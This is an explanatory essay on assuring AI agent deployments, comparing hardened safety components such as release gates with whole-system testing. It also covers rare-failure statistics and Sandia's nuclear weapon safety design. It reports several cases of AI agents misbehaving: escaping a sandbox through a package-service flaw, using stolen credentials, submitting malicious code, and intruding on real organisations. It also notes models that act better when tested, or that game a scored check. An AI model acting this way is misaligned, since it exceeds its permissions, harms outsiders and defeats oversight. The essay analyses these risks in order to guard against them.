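# Assuring AI deployments: hardened safety-critical components or whole-system testing

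## Is it the model, a component or the whole deployment that has to be safe?

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that establishes justified confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. It was developed for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where accidents are too harmful to rely on learning from them. Developers and users of artificial intelligence now need something similar, because many AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. An AI *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, change files and contact other computers, so it can act on a wrong output within seconds.

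Engineers can build such confidence in two broad ways. They can pick a few parts of the system, make them very strong, and argue that these parts prevent the worst outcomes even if everything else goes wrong. Or they can try to justify confidence in the whole system, with all its parts and connections in place. Either way, some of the most informative tests would wreck the system, harm outsiders or need conditions that nobody can stage.

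### A coding agent and its parts

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent as a programmer. The agent can read and change the repository that stores the company's source code, run shell commands, access the network and use company credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open other systems). The company also lets it merge its changes into the main version of the code and release that version to customers.

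*SafeHarness* (2026), a proposal for securing such agents, describes them with four symbols: a model M, a set of tools T, an execution environment E (files, databases, network) and a harness H, the ordinary software that runs the agent's loop. At step k, the harness gives the model a context cₖ, which contains all the text the model receives, and the model returns a response rₖ = M(cₖ). If the response requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the next context, cₖ₊₁. The model produces only text, so anything that reaches a customer or a stranger's server gets there through H, T and E. A stranger's text, in a bug report for example, can also enter cₖ₊₁ through them.

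A *deployment* is an AI model together with the software, permissions, networks, monitors and people through which it acts in one setting. A *component* is a part of the deployment with its own boundary and function. The coding agent's deployment has at least these:

| Component | Function | What its failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes commands and code changes | Faulty or harmful proposals |
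| Harness | Runs the loop and executes tool calls | Actions outside the agent's permissions |
| Sandbox | Isolates the agent's programs and limits what they can reach | Access to other company systems |
| Package service and network connection | Fetch software from outside | An unplanned route to the internet |
| Credential store | Holds keys and hands them out | Use of a key for the wrong purpose |
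| Release gate | Admits, changes or refuses each merge and release | Harmful code in customers' hands |
| Monitor | Records actions and raises alarms | Damage that nobody notices in time |
| Reviewers and operators | Approve changes, set permissions, stop the agent | Approval of a change that nobody understood |

OpenAI ran a package service called Artifactory so that its agents could install software without having access to the rest of the internet. In 2026, agents exploited a flaw in the service and reached the public internet, as Lu and Bengio (2026) recount in *AI Safety*. An engineer looking for safety-critical components might well overlook a package service because it seems to be only supporting infrastructure.

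Three harms will serve as examples: the agent could release code with a security hole or a back door to the company's customers, leak or misuse the company's credentials, or break into somebody else's computer. Lu and Bengio describe a roughly similar incident for each. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, whose instructions described a simulation, gained access to three real organisations.

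A *critical component* is one whose correct working is supposed to prevent a given harm whatever the other components do. The words "a given harm" matter. The release gate may be critical for the bad release, but it does nothing about a key that leaves through the network connection. *Hardening* a component means designing, simplifying, verifying and stress-testing it so that it keeps its safety function under fault or attack. For the release gate that might mean a short program on a separate machine, with its own key, which refuses any release that lacks a reviewer's signature. (Security engineers have a stricter ideal, the reference monitor, a gate that nobody can tamper with or get around and that is small enough to verify.)

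A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. A coding agent that holds a working release key while it reads a stranger's bug report is in a hazardous state, even if the report is innocent and no harm follows. Because the definition includes the surroundings, they affect what has to be assessed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US aviation regulator certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses flight software only in its role in a particular airplane. They also list drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, as a cause of failure in complex systems.

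### Assurance, testing and extreme conditions

*Whole-system assurance* is justified confidence that the whole deployment is acceptably safe in its setting. Testing, which means running the system and observing what happens, is only one source of that confidence. Others include analysis of the design, proofs about parts of the code and records from operation. Engineers often assemble this evidence into a structured argument called a safety case. Suppose the coding agent has made a thousand clean releases, none of which involved an instruction hidden in the documentation of a library it uses. That record is useful evidence, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it encountered such an instruction.

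A *full-scale test* runs the complete deployment, with its real components and connections, under the condition of interest. A *destructive test* ruins the thing being tested or damages its surroundings. With software, the damage is usually to the surroundings, because the agent, unlike a crashed test car, can easily be replaced with a fresh copy. A full-scale test of the coding agent could destroy a customer's database or an outsider's server. A company that wanted to observe directly whether a planted instruction could lead to a back door reaching its customers would have to be ready to send them one.

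The conditions that matter most are also the hardest to recreate in a test. Nuclear engineers write down a *design basis*, the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. *Extreme conditions* play a similar role for AI systems, and there are at least four kinds.

A determined attacker who can supply input to a model can trigger misbehaviour, and according to ekr's *AI security policy* (2026), a working draft, nobody yet knows how to remove that risk entirely. A rare input can also cause misbehaviour without an attacker. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in a neural network's input can produce chaotic changes in its output, and that nobody can test every case.

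A very long task is an extreme condition too. In Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), the computer engineer Daniel Alabi argues that a long-running task can create new risk as the agent gains capabilities, so a judgement made at the start becomes outdated. Access to dangerous tools is another extreme condition, and the tools may not look dangerous beforehand. Lu and Bengio retell the case of a man who asked his agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo it.

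These conditions can combine. A coding agent meets several at once when it is three days into a task with a release key and a stranger's text in its context. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list a broad enough set of worst cases for AI, because events can vary along so many dimensions.

### Where safety belongs

Much work on AI safety looks at the model alone. Developers attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (*red teaming*) and train them to refuse harmful requests, which is part of *alignment*, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to this focus in a March 2024 newsletter post, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model without first specifying a context.

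Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to lure people into opening a harmful page or file. Such an email can read exactly like an ordinary one that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harmful content is in the page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. A model could then avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Better training would not help, because the model never receives the information that separates the good request from the bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

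Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their post's title. It is about misuse, and they say it applies "less strongly" to accidents and planted instructions. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They also don't call red teaming or alignment useless.

The phishing example may not fully carry over to the coding agent, because it depends on a user who hides the context, whereas the company has every reason to provide that context. It could give the agent its tickets, customer records and security policy, so that the model could judge whether a deletion or a release is harmless. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model that knows enough to make such judgements needs very wide access. That breaks the rule of *least privilege*, under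 which each part of a system gets only the access its work requires. An agent that can read the customer records to check whether a deletion is safe can also leak them. This seems the stronger argument for a coding agent, because it doesn't depend on a malicious user.

Experiments that do not depend on hidden context also support looking beyond the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with the scientific agents built on them and concludes that a safety evaluation of the model does not count as one of the agent. It recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the coordinating logic changes, though it does not establish which of these causes the difference between model and agent. The value of a harness also depends on the model it surrounds. According to *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a harness with rules strict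 enough for one model blocks too much useful work when used with another. If that is right, the company could not buy a well-tested model and a well-tested harness and rely on their separate test results.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the original post in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model, that other measures belong to the system or its context, and that blanket statements against either do not help. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the range of options in *Position*, which sorts ways of restricting what a model can do into controlling the training data, changing the model's learned weights, and adding guardrails to the surrounding system.

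O'Keefe and his opponents are partly answering different questions. One is whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone, and the other is whether changing the model can make a deployment safer. The answer can be no to the first and yes to the second, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept when they recommend that models refuse certain requests. The two sides still disagree about how much the model should contribute to safety.

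Lu and Bengio report that in one of the Claude incidents an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while in another a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The targets were different, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the configuration error had left both agents connected to the internet, and at that point the model's own behaviour made a difference. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless place the primary defence against misalignment (an AI acting against its user's or developer's intent) downstream of the model, as they do for misuse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough.

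Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose background is in critical systems engineering, go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In an October 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they call aligning opaque models intractable and ask engineers to stop pursuing "safe AI" and work on the "safe use of AI" instead. They propose treating the model as an untrusted black box and having something outside it check its behavior while it runs.

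*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) illustrates the contrast in its title with a car. An AI may run the adaptive cruise control because a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the separate system intervenes, so the car is unreliable but not dangerous. Where no independent safety system exists, Winther and Fredriksen set three conditions for using a monitor that can switch control from the AI to a conventional controller. The monitor must detect trouble and hand over control before the system becomes unsafe, the conventional controller must be able to keep the system safe from then on, and neither the AI nor the monitor may be able to make that controller fail.

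For the coding agent, a bad release fits this pattern fairly well. The gate can block it and the old version stays in service, so customers lose only some time. A leaked key fits badly, because no fallback can make it secret again. The requirement that the AI be unable to disable its safeguards is also much harder to meet when the AI can write programs and look for flaws in the software that confines it. Winther and Fredriksen wrote about physical machines and did not cover the interaction between people and AI.

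Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems along a line from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Agents that write software are near the far end, where correct behaviour is hard to specify and check. A guard for such an agent may itself need AI, in which case they want it to differ from the agent and be demonstrably more reliable. Their position paper does not show how to meet this demanding condition for a coding agent.

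Besides strong guards, they want hazard analysis, several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident, and an assurance case for the deployed system in its context. Their reasons come from experience with aircraft. The 2024 paper reports that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The failures arose earlier, when people decided what those requirements should be. A component can therefore meet its specification and still contribute to an accident. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor feeding MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down.

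So the position that sounds most like a case for hardened components also calls for assurance of the whole deployment, and the remaining question is how much each can establish. If the coding agent's gate works, and every release must pass through it, the company can be confident that no code reaches customers without a reviewer's signature, however badly the model behaves. But a working gate does not show that the reviewer understood the code, or that the agent has no other way to publish. The company also could not have known to harden the gate rather than the package service without first analyzing the hazards of the whole deployment.

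## How much can testing the whole system show?

Instead of doing a hazard analysis, the software company could try running the whole deployment repeatedly, with the agent, the gate, the package service and the reviewers in place, and counting how often harmful code reaches a customer. If the count stays at zero, the company can use statistics to calculate how much it has learned.

### The limit that a clean record supports

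Let p be the probability that one trial ends in failure. If the trials are independent and p never changes, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a large p, a long clean run would be remarkable luck. Statisticians by convention rule out every p under which that luck had less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. People easily misread this limit as the system's actual failure rate, or as a value that the true rate has a 95% chance of falling below. A flawless system and one with a failure rate just under the limit can both pass every test. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

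Nuclear weapons accidents are an example of a small sample. By about 1968, accidents had exposed 23 American weapons to fire and none had detonated, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013). With n = 23, the upper limit on the chance of detonation is about 12%, more than 100,000 times the one in a million per accident that the 1968 safety standard allowed. Even if a flaw caused 3% of burning weapons to detonate, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no detonations among 23. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, safety engineers at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, concluded that there were too few accidents to support any statistically significant conclusion. They turned to studying how components behave in fires and crashes.

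Supporting a probability of one in a million by counting would have required about three million warhead trials without a failure. Nobody can burn that many warheads, but a software company can come closer to that number of trials. If one task takes the coding agent an hour, three million tasks would take a single copy 342 years and a thousand copies 125 days. Someone would also have to check every result, and could miss a good back door because it looks like ordinary code.

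Even a failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. An agent that runs a million tasks a day at that rate will fail once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chat models, which answer billions of queries daily. Weaver reports a similar problem among the weapons engineers. Before 1968, it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or to a lifetime. If each of ten thousand weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about one in a hundred.

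Under the 3/n limit, to support the claim that a deployment will average less than one failure over some period, the company needs a test with no failures that runs about three times as long, at the same number of tasks a day. A ten-year claim for the million-task agent would need about thirty years of testing.

### What aircraft software and driverless cars showed

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) gives the example of a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. That implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take over 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

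Engineers fix the bugs that testing reveals, but the last bugs cause failures so rarely that finding them takes about as long as demonstrating that they are absent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analyse, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A controller that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the one-in-a-billion target. Extrapolating the line gives that probability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

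Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They consider an engineer who starts with no view about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates look less plausible, and the probability of running another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A year without a failure therefore justifies only even odds of another. To justify better odds, the engineer needs other grounds for confidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, and the conclusion then depends heavily on those grounds.

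Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that rarely has to act but is quick to test. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, their one-in-a-billion target needs about 16 days of testing. They set such systems aside because flight controllers are not like this, but the coding agent's release gate is. It might make ten decisions a day, and if checking a signature takes a millisecond, three million tests take 50 minutes. Counting test results works much better for a small, fast component than for the deployment around it, provided that the test inputs resemble what the gate will meet in use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the same middle position on software in general, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that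 they miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

Road testing of driverless cars is the best-known attempt to establish safety by accumulating experience. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are somewhat better than human drivers would take billions of miles, because it means comparing two low death rates.

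Companies have since driven a good part of that distance with paying passengers. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo compared its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human benchmarks. They found a statistically clear reduction in injury crashes, including serious ones. Those miles are too few to support a similar finding about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would average only 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles and would have none more than half the time. Common harms take fewer miles to measure, and deaths take the most. Waymo also kept changing its software during those miles, so even the injury results come from a series of systems.

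### Assumptions that AI deployments break

All this arithmetic is optimistic, because it rests on assumptions that suit a coin better than an AI agent.

Testers can easily count too many trials as independent. Suppose the company's three million trials consist of a thousand tasks, each in three thousand slightly different versions, and a flaw shows up either in every version of a task or in none. The company then has only a thousand independent trials, and the limit is three in a thousand instead of one in a million. Agents that all run the same model can share a flaw in this way.

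Testing a language model only once on each input can miss harmful answers. Butler and Finelli point out that ordinary software is either right or wrong on a given input, so chance affects only which inputs it receives. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request later. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five open, safety-trained models. When they took each model's single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. A test with one answer per request would have missed both the size of the risk and the difference between the two models.

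The 3/n rule also requires the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. With language models, even small differences can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase their requests without trying to trick the target. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to about one in five with the worst of 25 rewordings. If the company's testers all phrase tickets in one style and its customers use another, a clean test record may be very weak evidence of a low failure rate in use.

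Testers can miss rare kinds of input even when they draw prompts from exactly the same distribution as deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of this type, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred.

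Test results also apply only if the system stays the same. Companies keep changing the model, its instructions and its tools, and a long task changes the agent's situation while it runs. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure probability per input, and note that otherwise a tester would have to estimate the probability separately for each point in the mission. For a coding agent on a three-day task, that means testing hour sixty as well as hour one, with everything that has accumulated in its context by then.

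The hardest assumption to defend seems to be that nobody is looking for the failure. If a random attempt succeeds once in a million times, an attacker who automates a million attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. A good attacker will do better by learning from each attempt, and can reuse whatever works. A failure rate measured in ordinary use therefore puts no upper limit on the rate under attack. The agent itself can also search for failures, as the agents that broke out through OpenAI's package service did. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than afterwards, and then more trials of the same kind don't help.

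### Making rare failures common enough to measure

Statistical methods can't solve some of these problems. But if the only difficulty is that failures are rare, testers can do much better than waiting for them to happen.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 times. A tester makes an altered copy that gives the same harmful answers once in ten times, so that each is a thousand times more likely than in the original. The tester therefore counts each harmful answer from the copy as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples from the copy, about 50 are harmful, which add up to 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. If the tester had taken 500 samples from the original instead, they would most likely have found no failures.

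In general, for k answers x₁, …, xₖ sampled from the altered copy,

risk ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · t(xᵢ)/u(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, t(x) is the probability of the answer under the original (target) model, and u(x) is its probability under the unsafe copy. The estimate equals the true risk on average, as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the copy is too different from the original, the ratios t/u vary widely and a few samples make up most of the sum.

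Most of the work is therefore in building a good copy. Angell and colleagues use *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals to make it less likely to refuse. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' word probabilities, and can also let the unsafe copy write only the opening of an answer before the original takes over. They then search for the combination of these settings that should give the steadiest estimates. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

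That is a real saving, but the method has been checked only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. The method also produces much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, but these rest on the theory. Angell and colleagues also note that a tester needs access to the model's weights, that the AI judge that labels answers as harmful can be wrong, and that the experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. They give a formula for longer conversations that multiplies the ratios for each turn. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, that product could easily vary too much to be useful.

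Several other 2026 papers address the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) separates estimating how often a rare event happens from exploring what such events look like, and offers methods for both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive search for rare events in the model's internal activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make a model consume extreme amounts of resources, covering 12 models, two of them frontier models. It also notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which measures behaviour on realistic prompts, loses resolution as events become rarer.

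Testers can also search for the most likely way a system could fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced one such method, *adaptive stress testing*, in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as the movements of other aircraft. It gets a reward for causing a near collision and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, which steers it towards failures that could plausibly happen. For the coding agent, the algorithm could control the tickets, package errors and web pages that the agent sees. A successful search gives engineers a specific failure to study and fix, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails. If the search finds nothing, it may have been a poor search, or the simulator may lack the relevant flaw. For example, tests with a simulated package service would have missed the bug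 that let OpenAI's agents out if the simulation didn't include that bug.

Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in an evaluation. This matters more for an agent with real tools than for a chat model whose harmful answers are only saved to a file.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that can forecast failures without causing any. Hydrologists use it to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. A test can then be informative even if no failure occurs, because a query with p = 0.001 is 1,000 times more likely to cause one than a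 query with p = 0.000001.

The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, theory suggests that the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve:

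Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting that score back gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of n queries, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

As an example of the formula, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Although nothing went wrong in the test, the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain one that produces the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

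To see whether such forecasts come true, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get instructions from Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Even with such large errors, the forecast can be useful to a developer who otherwise has only a test that found no failures and no estimate of what will happen at a hundred times the scale.

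Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that in a single pass. But a model can give dangerous instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a key term also gave good forecasts. So did one in which the model was given various developer instructions and chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does on more open-ended prompts.

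Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for whole answers. They randomly selected 30% of 7,725 reworded requests as a test set and used it to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the rest was only about twice as large as the test set, and different wordings of the same request could appear in both sets. This is much easier than forecasting a deployment a thousand times the size of the test.

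Extrapolation depends on the line staying straight beyond the last data point. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. One part is noise from having only a few top scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of input is missing from the test but present in deployment. The line then describes only the common inputs, and the forecast is too low, sometimes by a lot.

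Schwarzer and Niekum built an example around a model that must keep a password secret. Highly optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test set of 44 usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. The forecast was also too low on real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, for all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The behaviour being forecast on those prompts was mild, beginning a reply with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues had generated their queries for each substance from a single recipe, which may have made their tails unusually regular.

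A better forecasting method can't fix this if common inputs carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model instead, until its worst failures fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, with gentler training, the factor was 3.2. A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part that isn't scored. They checked for this with a 4-billion-parameter model in a version of the game with stricter instructions. The original model leaked the password 388 times in 8,064 longer samples, and the trained model never leaked it in the same number of samples. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method needs examples of the rare inputs during training, so it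 can't help with a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

These forecasts are also harder to make for the coding agent, because they need a number for how close each trial came to failure. A model's answer has one, the probability the model assigns to it, but a release that passes through an agent, a gate and a tired reviewer does not. The company could estimate the chance that the model proposes a back door, but it would need another way to measure how close each proposal came to reaching a customer.

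Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic to estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. Using real inputs would reduce the problem of unrepresentative test inputs. But the company would have to release the agent first and accept the risk of failures while it collected enough data for the first forecast.

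## How did nuclear weapon engineers assure safety without testing whole weapons?

Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, made safety depend on a few components whose behaviour in an accident its engineers could predict. It did so because counting accidents could not show that the weapons were safe. Sandia's published papers describe perhaps the clearest precedent for assuring a dangerous system through hardened components.

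### One switch at Goldsboro

With the first atomic bombs, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material outside the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could set off the ordinary explosives but not a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s the laboratories sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, which made it ready for immediate use. Safety then depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that most of these switches had small motors that ran on the aircraft's 28-volt supply. A short circuit that put 28 volts across the motor could therefore arm the weapon.

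On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other's parachute opened, and it landed with little damage. Weaver quotes a 1969 memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, who found that the breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of this bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage "ready/safe" switch, was still set to "safe" and kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

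Switches of this kind were not very dependable. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 25 that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment faults or human error. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many switches were in service, but the count suggests that the outcome at Goldsboro was fairly lucky.

One accident defeated three mechanisms because a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft undergoes much the same acceleration and changes in air pressure as one dropped on purpose, so sensors that measure these can't distinguish the two. Donnell concludes that accidents may mimic the intended flight, and that engineers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in a single accident, possibly in the worst order. In 1964, for example, a B-58 bomber carrying five weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana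 and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, which their designers had not anticipated, according to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012).

### The Walske criteria and the burned circuit boards

Two more B-52 crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, scattered radioactive material. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee between the military and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits for new weapons. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

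- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in *normal environments*, the expected conditions of storage and operation, in which the weapon has to stay fully reliable
- one in a million per accident in *abnormal environments*, in which the weapon no longer has to work but still has to be safe.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives the pre-arm signal, an early step in deliberate use. The letter cleared up earlier confusion about whether a probability referred to one weapon or all of them. It also assumed that the accident had already happened. Weaver notes that some agencies had previously included the chance of an accident in their calculations. A weapon that might well explode in a fire could therefore look safe as long as fires were rare.

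Nobody could demonstrate these probabilities from experience, because even the 23 weapons that had survived fires were far too few. Engineers had tried to calculate them instead, using large probability tables, fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a larger one) and computer models. Plummer and Greenwood report that this work relied on assumptions with no technical basis. For instance, analysts assumed that solder joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon.

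Sandia's new safety department began to test such assumptions on weapon parts. Weaver writes that the results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts or stray signals could force switches closed. Schlosser adds that charring could turn a fibreglass circuit board from an insulator into a conductor. The department displayed the damaged parts in a "burned board room" for Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials.

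These experiments showed that the existing estimates of the probability of detonation had little value, however sophisticated the mathematics, because ordinary parts failed in ways that nobody could predict. Plummer and Greenwood attributed the mistake to expecting insulation charred or solder melted in an accident to act as a safety device. The engineers decided to design a few parts to fail predictably and arrange the weapon so that it would stay safe whatever the other parts did.

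### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence

They called the resulting approach Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It aims for what Donnell calls *assured safety*: energy that could set off the weapon must not reach the parts needed for detonation until the weapon has become permanently unable to detonate. If this holds, engineers don't have to list every possible accident.

The first principle is *isolation*. Engineers enclose the explosives, the detonators and the electrical unit that fires them in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other dangerous forms of energy. They can then assume the worst about conditions outside the barrier, such as burnt wiring that carries the full aircraft voltage. Plummer and Greenwood remark that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also useless. The barrier therefore includes a *strong link*, a rugged mechanical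 switch that lets energy through only after it receives the right signal.

*Incompatibility* means that an accident must not be able to produce that signal by chance. A steady 28 volts is unsuitable because the aircraft is full of 28-volt wiring. A strong link responds to a *unique signal*, often a pattern of 24 events, each of which can be one of two types. If both types were equally likely and the events independent, a random sequence would match the pattern about once in 17 million tries (2²⁴). Electrical faults don't behave this way, so engineers also check each pattern against signals that could arise in use or in an accident.

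Most strong links allow only one try, and a wrong event locks the mechanism. The weapon doesn't store the pattern, so a crew has to supply it when they arm the weapon. An accidental fall like the one at Goldsboro could resemble a deliberate drop, but it would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

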